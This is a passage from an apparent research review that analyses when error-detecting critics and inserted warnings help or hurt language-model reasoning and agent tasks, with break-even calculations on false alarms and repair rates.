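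If the critic rescues a share r of the tasks the agent would have failed and causes it to fail a share d of the tasks it would have completed, the critic raises the success rate only if the agent's failure rate without it is greater than d / (r + d). This threshold resembles the break-even precision, but r and d describe whole tasks, so they already include the effects of missed failures and repeated false alarms.

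The critic had an overall AUROC of 0.94, but it made one agent much less accurate. MiniMax-M2.1 alone correctly answered 64.0% of the questions in HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. With the critic, it correctly answered between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the version. The same critic had much smaller effects on two other agents and improved neither on this test.

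The critic did help on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agents usually fail. In a trial on 50 tasks, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The critic turned about 12% of the failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. At those rates, it helps only when the agent fails more than 82% of the time. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

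Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a trial before using any critic. It takes few resources, but 50 tasks can give only a rough estimate when successes are rare. The 56% here is based on about five successes per run.

A model trained with RL can raise false alarms of its own. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave models solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error and counted how often a word such as "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. One form of RL raised the frequency of "wait" in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens. The model got better at using such words in response to errors rather than sound steps, but it also became more likely to use them overall.

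However, the word "wait" is not always a usable measure of such alarms. In 17 of 18 RL runs that began from models that didn't use the word, it remained almost absent, even though accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across the 18 runs.

RL at least discourages rechecking that turns a correct answer into a wrong one, but a separate detector will keep raising false alarms unless its designers measure them and adjust it.

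### An illustration with NeuReasoner's detector

Dong and colleagues do not report the precision of NeuReasoner's error detector, so we can only estimate it from the detector's accuracy (87.1%) and recall (84.8%) by making assumptions about both the test set and normal use.

If half the test samples were errors, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of correct samples that the detector does not flag. With 87.1% accuracy and 84.8% recall, that share is 2 × 87.1 − 84.8 = 89.4%, so the false-alarm rate is 10.6%. The rate would be higher, up to 12.9%, if errors were rarer in the test set, and lower if they were more common.

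Suppose that in normal use the detector checks 20 windows of text and one, or 5%, contains an error. On average it raises 0.85 true alarms and 19 × 0.106 = 2.0 false ones. Its precision is about 30%, which is below six of the eight thresholds in the table of break-even precision. Precision would reach Llama's threshold of 56% only if about 14% of the windows contained errors.

If the windows were independent, the chance of no false alarm in a chain with 20 sound windows would be 0.894²⁰, or about 11%. They overlap, so the real chance is probably higher.

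This calculation does not show that NeuReasoner does more harm than good. The thresholds come from other models, which had not been trained in long reasoning or in responding to the inserted rating. NeuReasoner's fine-tuning may help its models repair more errors after an alarm, but it may also make false alarms more harmful, because the fine-tuning examples always continue by naming a mistake.

On MATH-500, the complete system was more accurate than the fine-tuned model without detectors, so its interventions helped overall. Either its precision is higher than in this illustration or its break-even precision is low.

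### Why repair worked here

Yuan and colleagues gained only 1 point from retries even with a perfect detector, although one of their two models was also a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Part of the explanation is that their models reviewed a complete solution, including every step built on the error and the wrong final answer. Theron cut the solution at the error, before the model had built anything on it. Theron's low rating and "Wait" sentence also signalled that something was wrong, whereas Yuan's retry prompt was neutral.

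The two studies also cover different problems. Theron includes only faulty attempts at problems the model sometimes solves. The 1-point gain is an average over all problems, including those the model had already solved and those it may never be able to solve.

A rough calculation puts the results on the same scale, accuracy over all attempts. Of Qwen's 3,656 properly formatted attempts, 489 (13.4%) contained an error on a problem it sometimes solved. The "Wait" sentence led Qwen to correct 15.6 percentage points more of these errors than it did with its own percentages. With a perfect detector, the sentence would therefore add about 2.1 points to accuracy, and the 10% rating would add about 0.8.

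These figures are close to the 1 point that Yuan and colleagues found. They leave out any gains on problems that Qwen almost always or almost never solves, and they depend on the assumption that the sentence works equally well on errors in the first or last step, which the experiment excluded.

Choosing problems the model can solve is not enough to make repair work. Liu also focused on questions the model usually answered correctly, and fixed steering vectors still did not help. Researchers could measure how much a warning's timing matters by taking the same wrong solutions and comparing a warning at the first error with the same warning at the end.

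For the errors that Theron studied, starting again might work better than either. About 61% of Qwen's attempts at these problems were right, while inserting the "Wait" sentence corrected only 37% of the faulty ones. A fresh attempt after an error would probably succeed less than 61% of the time, because errors are more common on harder problems, but it could still beat 37%. However, restarting after a false alarm would discard a sound beginning, and Qwen reached the right answer from about nine in ten of those, even with a 10% rating.
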